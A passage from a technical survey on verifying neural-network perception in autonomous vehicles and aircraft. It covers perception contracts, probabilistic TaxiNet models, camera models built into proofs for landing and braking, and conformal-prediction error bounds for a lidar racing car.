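Other researchers have developed the same division of labour for systems with continuous positions and speeds. A perception contract assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of acceptable estimates. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it by two requirements. Let R be an invariant set of safe states, e the environmental conditions such as light and weather, h(x, e) the estimate that the camera and network produce, g the controller and f the vehicle's motion:

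- **Conformance:** for every x in R and every e in a stated range, h(x, e) is in M(x).
- **Correctness:** for every x in R and every estimate y in M(x), the next state f(x, g(y)) is in R.

The table above is a contract of this kind, with its seven states as R. Correctness corresponds to the bridging proof, and conformance corresponds to ψ(P).

The sets of acceptable estimates in M must be small enough that none of these estimates leads out of R, or correctness fails, but large enough that the real network conforms. Păsăreanu and colleagues make the sets as large as safety allows, without using data. *Verifying Controllers with Vision-Based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) uses data from the network as well as the safety requirement. Its M is an approximate abstraction, a simple stand-in for the camera and network that divides the states into regions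 and gives the acceptable estimates in each region by linear formulas. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga and colleagues, 2023) uses decision trees for the same purpose.

According to Miao and colleagues, Hsieh's group used program analysis to verify correctness for a camera-guided lane-keeping vehicle, but checked conformance only on recorded inputs and outputs. Păsăreanu and colleagues likewise say that the group measured how close a real network is to the abstraction, but that the measurement doesn't provide a system-level guarantee.

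### Acting on the riskiest possibility

Miao and colleagues apply the contract in reverse while the vehicle is moving. Given an estimate y, they consider every true state for which y would be acceptable. In the taxiing example, an estimate of "centre, straight" is acceptable in five of the seven states, so it rules out only two: the right band heading right and the left band heading left. The controller then acts as if the vehicle were in the riskiest remaining state. Similarly, if the car ahead could be anywhere from 20 to 30 metres away, the controller brakes as if it were 20 metres away.

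They prove that this keeps the vehicle in R if the network conforms to the contract and the states can be ranked by risk so that any action safe in one state is also safe in every less risky state. Distance to the car ahead gives such a ranking, since braking hard enough for a short gap is also hard enough for a long one.

Steering does not seem to allow a ranking of this kind. A car can safely steer left at the right edge of a lane but not at the left edge, so the right edge cannot rank as riskier. By the same reasoning, the left edge cannot rank as riskier either. Miao and colleagues illustrate their ranking with distance from the centre of the lane, which treats the two edges as equally risky, so the theorem's condition appears to fail for that ranking. The method could still work in practice if the network rarely confuses left and right.

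The experiment used a simulated car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car in front. Three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. The controllers kept the car safe in all of them when given the true state. With camera-based networks, the car stayed safe only in the nine scenarios with clear skies. The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe, and the car took only 2.8% longer on average to finish them.

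Miao and colleagues traced the remaining 12 failures to non-conformance. They had trained another neural network on data to predict the sets of possible states, instead of calculating the sets from a verified contract. In tests on new scenarios, the true state lay in the predicted set 91.2% of the time, and the theorem does not cover the other 8.8%.

### From worst cases to probabilities

A network that breaks its contract only rarely might still be safe enough. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) points out that contracts cannot measure how safe such a network is, because they give no result once the network breaks them. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) instead estimates the probability that an aircraft using TaxiNet leaves the taxiway.

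They start from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network reports each value for each true value. This is the one for heading:

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

When the aircraft is heading straight, the network reports this in 4,748 of 7,035 images, or 67.5%. In 30.4% it reports that the aircraft is heading left. Păsăreanu and colleagues replace the camera and network with these percentages and similar ones for position. The size of the resulting model depends only on the number of possible estimates, so a larger network would not make it larger.

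This version divides the taxiway into five bands instead of three. The paper presents its safety probabilities as graphs, but it also prints the complete model, from which the first few steps are easy to calculate. Suppose the aircraft starts in the centre, heading straight:

1. With probability 0.27 the controller turns right, mostly because the network wrongly reports a left heading. The aircraft is now one band to the right and pointing right.
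2. With probability 0.20 the controller goes straight instead of correcting, and the aircraft reaches the outermost band.
3. With probability 0.17 it goes straight again and leaves the taxiway.

Multiplying these gives about 0.9%. Leaving on the left is far less likely, so the total probability of leaving on either side after three decisions is also about 0.9%. The probability of turning more than 35 degrees in the same three decisions is about 1.7%.

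### Rejecting doubtful images

Păsăreanu and colleagues then added a run-time check that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. They used decision-tree learning to find patterns of activity inside the network that accompany errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One pattern, defined by eight conditions on individual units, matched 755 of the 5,554 images used to find the patterns, and the network was wrong on all 755.

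Of the 11,108 inputs, 9,125 (82.1%) passed the check. On those inputs, the network reported the correct heading 76% of the time, compared with 70% on all inputs, and the correct band 65.8% of the time, compared with 62.4%. Small improvements in accuracy compound because an aircraft needs several bad estimates in a row to leave the taxiway. With the check, the same three-step calculation gives a 0.4% probability of leaving the taxiway and a 0.8% probability of turning too far, less than half the earlier figures.

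When an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it gives up after ten failures in a row. The paper puts the probability of giving up at around one in a million, but its model treats every new image as an independent draw. Two images taken a moment apart show the same shadow or glare, so a second failure is much more likely after a first. The model makes the same assumption about errors in the network's estimates, which matters because repeated errors in the same direction are what take the aircraft off the taxiway.

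The percentages are also uncertain because they come from a finite sample. In 2,101 images with a left heading, the network never reported a right heading, so the model gives this error a probability of zero. A true error rate of 0.1% could produce the same count. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the safety probabilities, but within a two-hour limit they could do so only for the first three decisions, and they had to leave out the errors with a count of zero.

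### Bright and dark taxiways

A probability calculated from a set of images applies only when the system receives similar images. For example, when Watson and colleagues divide the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones, the network reports the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones.

They then calculated the probability of an error (leaving the taxiway or turning too far) over two blocks of 20 steps each. They assumed that the aircraft starts in the centre, heading straight, with a probability of at least 90%, and used the worst distribution of starting states that this allows.

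| Lighting in the two blocks | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images in a single model | 30.7% |

The single model overestimates the danger tenfold on a bright taxiway and greatly underestimates it on a dark one. Most of the danger comes from poor light, so restricting the system to bright conditions would remove most of it, but the 30.7% figure alone does not show this.

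Watson and colleagues also derive a rule for runs of any length, using a condition on the probabilities of the aircraft's possible states that works like an invariant. If the condition holds before a block, the probability of an error in that block is at most ε, and the condition holds again afterwards for the runs without an error. The probability of an error within k blocks is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. For bright light they prove this with ε = 0.01, which gives a bound of about 10% for ten blocks and 63% for a hundred. The bound is cautious, but it approaches 1 as the run gets longer, whereas the invariant for the crosswind car rules out errors in runs of any length.

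Watson and colleagues warn that the high probabilities come from a coarse model and that readers should take them "with a grain of salt". The images also cover only two lighting conditions, and a wet taxiway at dusk may look unlike either set. Pasareanu says in her slides that when data are unrepresentative, a system should at least be safe in the average case, which is a reasonable minimum but not a proof.

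### The unproved premise

Nobody has proved that a real camera and network meet a condition of this kind on every image the camera might produce, and Păsăreanu and colleagues call such a proof infeasible for TaxiNet. The obstacles include the size of the network and the lack of a mathematical description of the camera and its surroundings. Some researchers working on landing systems supply that description by including a model of the camera in the proof. Others use statistics to bound the perception error, with a stated probability that the bound holds.

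## Vision-based landing: putting a model of the camera inside the proof

For taxiing, researchers left the camera out of the proof because nobody can specify which lists of pixels are pictures of a taxiway. The proof can instead include a camera model, a function G that calculates the image from the aircraft's state s. A neural solver can then treat the camera model and the network N as a single function, N(G(s)), whose inputs are a few distances and angles. The proof covers the steps from physical state to image to steering command, so it needs no separate condition on what the network reports.

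Landing suits this approach because a runway has a simple, known shape. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) reduces the runway to two parallel lines, 40 metres apart and 3,000 metres long, and calculates how they would appear in an image from a camera on the aircraft.

### One corner of the runway

They use a pinhole camera model, in which light from each point travels in a straight line through a tiny hole onto a flat sensor. An object twice as far away therefore looks half as large. The image has 16 by 16 pixels, each either 0 or 1. For an aircraft flying level, a point on the ground that is X metres to the right, Y metres below the camera and Z metres ahead appears at:

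- column = 8 + k × X/Z
- row = 8 − k × Y/Z

Rows are numbered from the bottom, and row 8 is the middle of the image. The constant k is 16 times the focal length divided by the sensor's width. The paper gives a focal length of 400 mm but no sensor width, so we assume a width of 200 mm, which makes k equal to 32.

Now put the aircraft 400 metres before the runway, 60 metres up and in line with its centre. The near left corner is 20 metres to the left, so X is −20:

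- column = 8 + 32 × (−20/400) = 6.4
- row = 8 − 32 × (60/400) = 3.2

The corner falls in column 6, row 3, counting from zero. The far left corner is 3,400 metres away and appears at column 7.8, row 7.4. The left edge of the runway is the line between these two points, and every pixel it crosses becomes 1.

Such an image is so coarse that, at this distance, any altitude from just over 50 metres to 62.5 metres puts the runway's near corner in the same pixel. The network can therefore distinguish these altitudes only by the rest of the runway's outline, if at all.

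### Turning the camera into a network

The formulas above divide by Z, which most neural solvers can't handle. Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoid this problem by using the positions of the runway's corners in the image to describe the aircraft's state, instead of describing it in metres. The division then becomes part of the change of coordinates, outside the function that the solver analyzes.

In the new coordinates, a runway edge crosses one side of a pixel if the numbers in each of two pairs have opposite signs. ReLU units can test this because |a + b| is smaller than |a| + |b| only when a and b have opposite signs, and |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The camera model is therefore a network whose weights come from geometry instead of training.

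It is much larger than the controller. The test takes 68 units per pixel for each edge of the runway, or about 35,000 units for both edges, while the controller has two layers of 128 units. For an image of TaxiNet's size, each edge would need almost five million units.

This network can't produce exactly the same images as the pinhole camera, although Santa Cruz and Shoukry state that it does. A ReLU network's output changes continuously with its input, whereas a pixel jumps from 0 to 1. The sign test gives zero when the edge misses the pixel and a negative number when the edge crosses it, so a further step has to turn that number into a 1.

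### What the landing proof covers

The proof has four steps:

1. Divide the new coordinates into 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 cubes.
2. For each cube, run the camera model and controller at the centre, and calculate where the aircraft could be 0.1 seconds later. Add a margin for the rest of the cube, on the assumption that the controller's output there differs from its output at the centre by at most μ (mu).
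3. Check that no sequence of 20 such steps reaches an unsafe state, and find the largest μ for which this holds.
4. Use a neural solver to prove that the output really does stay within μ of its central value throughout each cube.

The third step is the bridging proof, and the fourth proves ψ for the camera and controller together. Santa Cruz and Shoukry found a μ of 1.1 and report that the network is safe. The solver averaged 76 seconds per cube in the batches they timed (100 random cubes and the first 500). At that rate, all 4,096 cubes would take about 86 hours.

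The system assertion is weak because it rules out only one state, in which the aircraft is 800 metres along the runway axis and 200 metres up, with a pitch of 1 radian (57 degrees). An aircraft that hit the ground short of the runway would satisfy it. The paper also states two assertions that are more useful, that the aircraft eventually reaches the ground with its pitch at zero and that it lands before the runway ends, but the experiment doesn't check them. Twenty steps are two seconds of flight, or 50 metres. The value of μ is also generous, since the controller outputs a pitch rate and 1.1 radians per second is 63 degrees per second.

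The environment model as printed also seems to contain errors. The equations of motion increase the aircraft's distance and altitude at each step, but the example flight starts 1,000 metres out and ends at 5 metres. Reversing the sign of the speed would fix that. The error in pitch is harder to fix. In the worked example, raising the nose by 5 degrees should move the runway's near corner about three rows down the image, but the paper's formula leaves the corner in place because it tilts the runway about its near end instead of tilting the camera. These may be mistakes in the write-up. A solver could not have detected them, because it takes the camera model as given.

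### A camera learned from examples

Most scenes can't be described by a formula as simple as the one for two lines. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a network trained to generate the images. In its version of the taxiing problem, a small aircraft with a camera on its wing moves along a runway at 5 metres per second. Each image has 8 by 16 greyscale pixels, so the controller receives 128 numbers.

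Their camera model is a generative adversarial network, or GAN. It consists of a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which classifies images as real or generated. The two train against each other until the generator's images look real. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading, and two latent variables, extra numbers that account for differences between images taken at the same distance and heading, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. The training data were 10,000 flight-simulator images, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway. Because most solvers need plain ReLU networks, the researchers then trained a smaller one, with four layers of 256 units, to imitate the generator.

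They divided the possible distances and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a solver found the lowest and highest steering angles that the controller could command across all states in the cell and all values of the latent variables. From these ranges they calculated which cells the aircraft could reach next, much as Julian and Kochenderfer did for HorizontalCAS.

If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error, it stays on the runway. The analysis is inconclusive when the aircraft starts near the edge and points outwards. For starts anywhere on the runway with a heading within 10 degrees of straight, the set of reachable states shrinks within 16 seconds to a small region near the centreline and then stops changing. That region is an invariant, so the result holds indefinitely.

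The solver allows the worst latent values at every step, so the proof covers any sequence of images the generator can produce, including a long run of misleading ones. Unlike the probability calculations for TaxiNet, the proof doesn't assume that errors in successive images are independent.

### Images the generator cannot draw

The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, though. If rain, glare, dirt on the lens or a parked vehicle makes the aircraft's camera record an image outside that set, the theorem doesn't apply to it. Katz, Corso and colleagues acknowledge this, and leave other weather and times of day to future work.

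For the proof to carry over in full, every real image would have to equal G(s, z) for the true state s and some allowed latent values z. Katz, Corso and colleagues measured how far this is from true. For each training image, they found the closest image that the generator can produce for the same state. Changing one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1. The measure clearly identified a poor generator that kept leaving out parts of the centreline, so it is useful for choosing between generators.

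It doesn't close the gap. The proof doesn't cover a training image unless the generator can reproduce it exactly, even though the generator learned from it. One could instead prove the controller safe for every image within some distance of a generated one, and the paper suggests combining its method with pixel noise in this way. That would cover small discrepancies, but a parked vehicle changes too many pixels.

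The researchers also chose the allowed range of the latent variables, which determines which images the proof has to cover. In training, the variables ran from −1 to 1. After the first verification results, the researchers found that values near the ends often produced flawed images, so they cut the range to between −0.8 and 0.8. This hardly affected the distances to the training images.

Luo and Liu (*From Decoupled to Coupled*, 2026) start from an image, such as one of an aircraft parked at an airport, and altered copies of it, instead of modeling the camera. They prove that a network finds the aircraft's landmarks to within a set error in every weighted average of these images. An altered patch can fade in or out, but it can't appear somewhere new unless one of the copies shows it there. The proof covers a single run of the network and does not include a moving vehicle.

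### Moving the objects in a picture

Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, return to geometry but allow several moving objects. They cut a picture into parts, such as the two arms of a jointed pendulum, and give each part its own rotation and shift, calculated from the system's state. A mask records how much of each pixel a part covers. For one part on a background, the pixel's value is:

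mask × part's colour + (1 − mask) × background colour

If a white pole on a black background covers between 0 and 30% of a pixel over some range of angles, the pixel's brightness lies between 0 and 0.3. The method calculates such bounds for every pixel, then bounds the controller's output and the next state.

These bounds contain every image the drawing rule can produce, with no learned approximation. Estornell and colleagues tested the method on three simulated control tasks, with colour images up to 100 by 100 pixels. Bounding one image of that size took 4 to 26 seconds. They report useful bounds on the state for several steps ahead, but not what share of starting states is safe. The bounds loosen with each step and tend to be looser for larger images.

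The method works only if the scene divides cleanly into known parts. Simple simulations draw their images from a list of such parts, but no such list exists for a real street. Estornell and colleagues say that real-world use would require further guarantees about the difference between simulation and reality.

### One image for each state

Latent variables let a generator produce more kinds of image, but they make proofs harder. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that latent variables do more harm than good, because they have no physical meaning and nobody knows how wide their ranges should be. A wide range adds images to the solver's search that no camera would take. The paper's camera model, a deterministic world model, has no latent variables and produces exactly one image for each state.

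They compared it with a GAN on four simulated tasks with grey images of 96 by 96 pixels. From the same sets of starting states, the bounds on how well the system meets its safety property were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with the GAN. Over 20 steps, the analysis proved either that the property held or that it was violated for about 99% of starting states for a car climbing a hill, 96% for a pendulum, 92% for a pole balanced on a cart, and 44% for a braking car. These figures include the states proved to violate the property, so the share proved safe may be much lower. Twenty steps last 0.4 seconds for the pole and 2 seconds for the car.

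With one image per state, the proof covers no variation in light or weather. Geng and colleagues instead respond by measuring how closely the model matches the original camera. They also train the model to match it, by penalizing generated images that make the controller act differently than the originals would. In closed-loop tests from 20 starting states, runs with the model differed from runs with the original images by less than 1% of the range of states on three tasks, and by 4.5% on braking.

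This measure is sensible because an error in the image matters only if it changes the controller's output. However, it makes the camera model depend on the controller. A retrained controller may react to parts of the image that the model draws badly, so engineers would have to recheck the camera model and perhaps retrain it.

### A sun that can move

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, keep latent variables but give them a physical meaning. In their model of a car's camera, the latent variable is the sun's height, from 0 to 90 degrees. The car's distance to an obstacle determines the shapes in the image, and the sun's height changes their colour and brightness. A reader can therefore tell which conditions the proof is meant to cover, which is impossible with a GAN's latent variables.

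The task is emergency braking. The car starts up to 60 metres from a stationary obstacle, at up to 30 metres per second, and has to stop before reaching it. The images are 32 by 32 pixels, and each run lasts 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds. A longer proof would add nothing, because the simulated car slows by 2.53 metres per second every second even without braking, so it always stops within 11.9 seconds.

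Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, had introduced the task, using a GAN to model the camera. Analyzing the camera, controller and motion separately loses precision, because it pairs every state in a cell with every command possible anywhere in that cell. They kept each state linked to its own command by combining the three into one function, and several steps into one larger network. Their method still left 38% of the 10,000 cells of starting states undecided.

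Akinwande and colleagues settled all of them, using the same GAN. They ran random tests to find crashes, calculated forwards from the starting states, and worked backwards from the obstacle. The car is safe if it starts in any of 6,536 cells, and each of the other 3,464 contains at least one start that leads to a crash. Most of these crashes would happen with any controller. At the model's full braking of 7.93 metres per second squared, a car at 30 metres per second needs about 57 metres to stop, and by the same calculation a crash is unavoidable from about 32% of all starting states.

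With colour images and the adjustable sun, they proved 4,677 cells safe and found crashes in 3,498. Nearly all of the remaining 1,825 were cells they had not yet analyzed.

| Work | Camera model | Largest image | Length of run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Cruz and Shoukry | pinhole geometry | 16 × 16, black and white | 20 steps | reported safe; no share given |
| Katz, Corso and colleagues | GAN | 8 × 16, grey | unlimited | safe from most of the runway at small heading errors; no share given |
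| Estornell and colleagues | separately moving parts | 100 × 100, colour | several steps | bounds on the state; no share given |
| Geng and colleagues | one image per state | 96 × 96, grey | 20 steps | 44% to 99% decided, safe or unsafe |
| Akinwande and colleagues | GAN | 32 × 32, grey | 238 steps | 65% safe, 35% with a crash |
| Akinwande and colleagues | adjustable sun | 32 × 32, colour | 238 steps | 47% safe, 35% with a crash, 18% undecided |

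As in the cruise-control example, a controller that always braked fully would do at least as well, even without a camera.

### Measured fidelity and what it can support

Akinwande and colleagues compared their camera models with simulator images not used in training. The colour model scored 0.823 for structural similarity, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.489 for an earlier colour GAN and 0.449 for the grey GAN. The only braking result with no undecided cells relies on the grey GAN, the least faithful of the three models.

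The colour result also uses a simpler network than the original benchmark to estimate distances. The original type of network was more accurate, with an average error of 0.17 metres instead of 0.38, but it was much harder to analyze. In ten hours of computing, the researchers proved 10 cells safe with it and 120 with the simpler one. An engineer may therefore have to choose between a more accurate network and one that is easier to prove safe.

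Adding the sun's height extends the proof to a condition that the GANs did not represent explicitly, and more latent variables could add others, such as fog. Each new variable needs training images that show the condition and gives the solver another input to cover. The proof still excludes conditions that nobody thought to model. Even for sunlight, it covers only the changes that the model learned to generate. A low sun also casts long shadows, which a change in colour and brightness probably can't reproduce.

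Measured fidelity has a different weakness, because the figures are averages and a proof needs a limit that always holds. Suppose someone could show that the braking commands for a real image and its modelled version never differ by more than 0.05. The solver could then widen every range of commands by 0.05, and any proof that still worked would apply to the real car. An average difference of 0.05 would not justify this, because the difference could still be much larger for rare images.

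Crashes found in a model are easier to use than proofs, since engineers can replay them with the original camera and see whether they happen there too. Both Geng's and Akinwande's groups state that their guarantees hold only for the modelled camera, and that they have only measured how closely it resembles the original. The original camera was itself simulated, so it also differs from a real camera on a road. Geng and colleagues propose to bound the difference between real and modelled runs statistically, which would give a guarantee that holds with a stated probability.

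## A lidar racing car: perception error bounded by statistics

A proof can also take its perception error bound from measurements. The bound then holds only with some probability, and so does the conclusion, although every step after the bound is still deductive. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) presents such an argument for a tenth-scale racing car that uses lidar to take a corner, and for a simpler simulated car that estimates its position from camera images.

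### The racing car

Lidar measures distance by sending out laser rays at fixed angles and recording how far each one travels before it hits something. In *Case Study* (2019), Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues had worked with the same type of car, whose lidar can produce 1,081 rays per scan. They included a geometric model of every ray in the proof, and their tool could handle only about 40.

Geng and colleagues leave the lidar out of the proof, as Păsăreanu and colleagues did with TaxiNet's camera. A network turns a scan of 21 rays into two estimates, the car's distance from a reference path and the error in its heading. A particle filter smooths these estimates. It keeps 2,000 guesses of the car's position, moves each one according to the equations of motion, and gives more weight to those that fit the network's estimates. The controller adds the two estimates and steers 15 degrees to one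 side or the other, depending on the sign of the sum. It does this ten times a second for 50 steps per run.

In place of a lidar model, the proof needs a limit on how far this sum can be from its true value.

### From nine runs to an error bound

Conformal prediction turns a sample of past errors into a bound on the next one. Suppose that nine runs of a vehicle had these largest errors, in centimetres and in order of size:

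2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 11, 15

Now the vehicle makes a tenth run under the same conditions. If nothing distinguishes this run from the others, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are ranked by largest error. It has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case its largest error is at most 11 cm. So 11 cm bounds the error in the next run with a probability of at least 80%.

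In general, with N runs and an allowed failure probability α, the bound is the kth smallest error, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. For nine runs and α = 0.2, k is 8, so the bound is the eighth smallest error. For nine runs and α = 0.05, k is 10, which is more than the number of runs, so there is no bound. A 95% bound needs at least 19 runs.

The method works for any distribution of errors, but it assumes that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the old and new runs is equally likely.

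The example uses only the largest error from each run because errors within a run tend to be similar. An awkward corner affects several scans in a row, so 50 readings from one run are not 50 independent samples. A bound on the largest error also bounds the error at every step of the run.

### What many small risks add up to

One could instead calculate a separate bound for each step, but every step then adds another chance of failure. If A is the event that the bound fails at the first step and B that it fails at the second, then:

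Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B) − Pr(A and B)

The last term is subtracted because the sum counts runs with both failures twice. Leaving it out never makes the right-hand side smaller, so Pr(A or B) is at most Pr(A) + Pr(B). Adding events one at a time gives the union bound: the probability that at least one of n events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

If an error bound fails with probability 0.001 at each of 200 steps, the probability that it fails at least once in the run is at most 0.2. The exact probability depends on how the failures are related. It is 0.2 if no run has more than one failure, about 0.18 if the failures are independent, and 0.001 if they always happen together. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) likewise notes that learned predictions can be correlated in any way across steps, so bounds for single steps don't cover a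 whole run until something like the union bound combines them.

Splitting a total of 0.05 across the racing car's 50 steps would leave 0.001 for each step. With 1,000 calibration runs, the formula then picks the largest error observed at each step, even if it is an outlier. Scoring each run by its largest error avoids this. The bound for the whole run is then the 951st smallest of the 1,000 scores, which leaves out the 49 worst runs.

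### Why one bound for the whole track proves less

Most of the car's perception error occurs near the corner. A single bound has to be wide enough for the corner, so the proof must allow the same error on the straight.

A loose bound adds cases to the proof because the controller steers fully right or fully left depending on the sign of the estimated sum of the two errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true sum is 0.2, so the car should steer right. If the estimate can be off by up to 0.3, it lies between −0.1 and 0.5, and the proof has to cover both turns. With a local bound of 0.05, the estimate lies between 0.15 and 0.25, and only the right turn is possible. Ten uncertain steps in a row can produce 1,024 branches, including a car that has steered the wrong way all ten times.

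Geng and colleagues therefore divide the track into rectangular regions. A run's score for a region is its largest error while the car was there, and conformal prediction gives each region a bound that fails with a probability of at most αᵢ. By the union bound, the probability that any region's bound fails during a run is at most the sum of the αᵢ. They set this sum to 0.05 and split it among at most nine regions instead of 50 steps. If nine regions share it equally and all 1,000 runs pass through a region, that region's bound is the 996th smallest score. Using the 996th score is stricter than using the 951st, but the scores on the straight are much smaller.

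They also let the shares differ, so that a region with large errors can use more of the 0.05. They chose the regions and their shares with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best candidates so far. The algorithm used separate runs from those that set the bounds. Using the same runs for both would favour regions whose errors happened to be small in that sample, making the bounds too narrow for a new run.

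Let vₖ be the error at step k, xₖ the car's state and H(x) the bound for the region that contains x. The argument is now:

- measured: Pr(|vₖ| ≤ H(xₖ) at every step of the run) ≥ 0.95
- proved: if |vₖ| ≤ H(xₖ) at every step, the run satisfies Φ
- therefore: Pr(the run satisfies Φ) ≥ 0.95

The second line is the bridging proof, which contains no probabilities and allows for the worst sequence of errors within the bounds. The 95% carries over to the last line because Φ holds in every run in which the bounds hold. Φ may also hold in some of the other runs, so 0.95 is a minimum.

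### How much the regions gained

Geng and colleagues generated 4,000 runs of the racing car, each starting in a 0.2 by 1 metre box in the first hallway. They used 1,000 runs to choose the regions, 1,000 to set the bounds and 2,000 as a test. For comparison, they tried an earlier method that sets a different bound for each time step, regardless of where the car is.

| Error bounds | Proved distance from the walls | Test runs within the bounds | Computing time |
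|---|---|---|---|
| 4 regions | 16.6 cm | 97.1% | 226 hours |
| 8 regions | 21.1 cm | 97.4% | 211 hours |
| 9 regions | 21.0 cm | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| By time step, best result | 20.0 cm | 94.7% | 198 hours |

Setting bounds by region gains about a centimetre here, but with only four regions the result is worse than with bounds by time step. More test runs stayed within the bounds than the 95% target requires. Geng and colleagues think the cause is probably the union bound, which assumes that failures in different regions never coincide.

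To keep the number of branches manageable, the analysis merges similar ones into a larger set that contains them all. The proof remains valid but becomes less precise. With at most 25 branches per step, the proof took 49 hours and guaranteed a distance of only 9 cm from the wall. Raising the limit above 100 did not change the guaranteed distance, because the car comes closest to the wall just after the corner, before the number of branches grows.

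A distance of 21 cm may not be enough. The equations treat the car as a point, but its front axle is 22.5 cm ahead of its centre of mass, so a car facing the wall with its centre of mass 21 cm away would already have hit it. Ivanov and colleagues had required 30 cm.

The regions help more in the second case study, Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A network estimates the car's position from an image of 400 by 600 pixels, and the controller, another network, receives the true speed. Of 4,000 runs with 90 steps each, 500 were used to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the bounds and 2,000 for testing. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary version of the work, directly compares the regions with a single global bound. With one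 bound, the proof could at worst place the car only within an interval of 0.939 units, more than half the valley's width of 1.8. Seven equal regions reduced this to 0.203, and seven optimized regions to 0.115.

Bounds by time step gave 0.225, or 0.177 after Geng and colleagues tuned them better. They also took only about 48 hours of computing, compared with more than 250 for seven regions. When the interval of possible positions straddles a boundary between regions, the proof has to cover each side separately.

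### What the 95% refers to

The 95% is an average over runs with random starting points, and the bounds may hold less often from a particular start. In the mountain-car comparison, the calibration runs started anywhere in an interval of 0.1, but the proof covered only starts in the middle fifth of that interval. If all the failures came from starts in that fifth, a quarter of the runs starting there would break the bounds.

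The coverage guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. If the calibration runs happen to be unusually good, the bounds will be too narrow every time they are used. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) uses a stricter guarantee, which holds for the actual calibration set with a stated confidence. With 1,000 runs, being 99% confident of at least 95% coverage means using about the 966th smallest score instead of the 951st.

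A failure chance of up to 5% in five seconds of driving is far too high for a real vehicle. Under the formula, reducing it to one in a million takes at least 999,999 calibration runs, and more if that one-in-a-million chance must be split among several regions.

If the only aim is to estimate how often the car crashes under fixed conditions, counting crashes is simpler and can give a stronger result. If all 2,000 test runs had ended safely, one could say with 95% confidence that the car crashes in fewer than 0.15% of such runs. But that result would apply only to the system tested, while the bridging proof also covers a different lidar or network, provided its errors stay within the same bounds.

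### A new track, a new surface or a new sensor

Conformal prediction requires calibration runs that are like the runs in use. The mountain-car images were blurred in a way that the network had not met in training, but this did no harm to the guarantee, because the calibration images had the same blur. A change after calibration is different:

- **A new track** has walls in other places, so the environment model changes, and regions drawn on the old track no longer fit. Both the calibration and the bridging proof have to start again.
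- **New weather, surfaces or sensors** change the errors but not the walls or the equations of motion. Engineers need new calibration runs. If the new bounds are no wider than the old ones in any region, the old bridging proof still applies.
- **A new controller** takes the car through different states and may meet different errors there. It needs new runs and a new proof.

Ivanov and colleagues proved seven steering networks safe using a lidar model without reflections, then drove a real car ten times with each network. With most of the shiny surfaces in the hallway covered, 64 of the 70 runs were safe. With the surfaces uncovered, only 47 were safe, and two networks that had each completed nine safe runs dropped to none and two. A reflected ray makes a wall look like open space, and *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) shows such false gaps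 in real scans from this car.

Calibration runs in the uncovered hallway would have included these errors. But the 4,000 racing runs of Geng and colleagues appear to be simulated, so their 95% figure applies to the simulated lidar. Waite and colleagues leave the step from simulation to a real vehicle for future work.

Using the bounds to steer can also invalidate them. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes vehicles that adjust their safety margins to the measured errors. The new margins change how the vehicles move, which may change the errors. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, have a similar problem with a taxiing aircraft. They use conformal prediction to compute a set of positions that probably contains the true one, and a filter called a shield permits only actions acceptable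 in all of them. They want a guarantee for the images that the shielded aircraft encounters, but the shield affects which images those are. Geng and colleagues avoid this problem because their controller does not use the bounds.

Some methods tolerate a limited change in the error distribution. If no event's probability differs by more than 0.03 between calibration and use, a 95% bound still holds at least 92% of the time. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) derives such a limit by assuming that the error distribution changes gradually as a vehicle moves away from the states in its calibration data. Justifying the assumed rate of change takes more than the calibration data, which can't show how errors are distributed in states they don't cover.

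### Assumed probabilities for pilots and intruders

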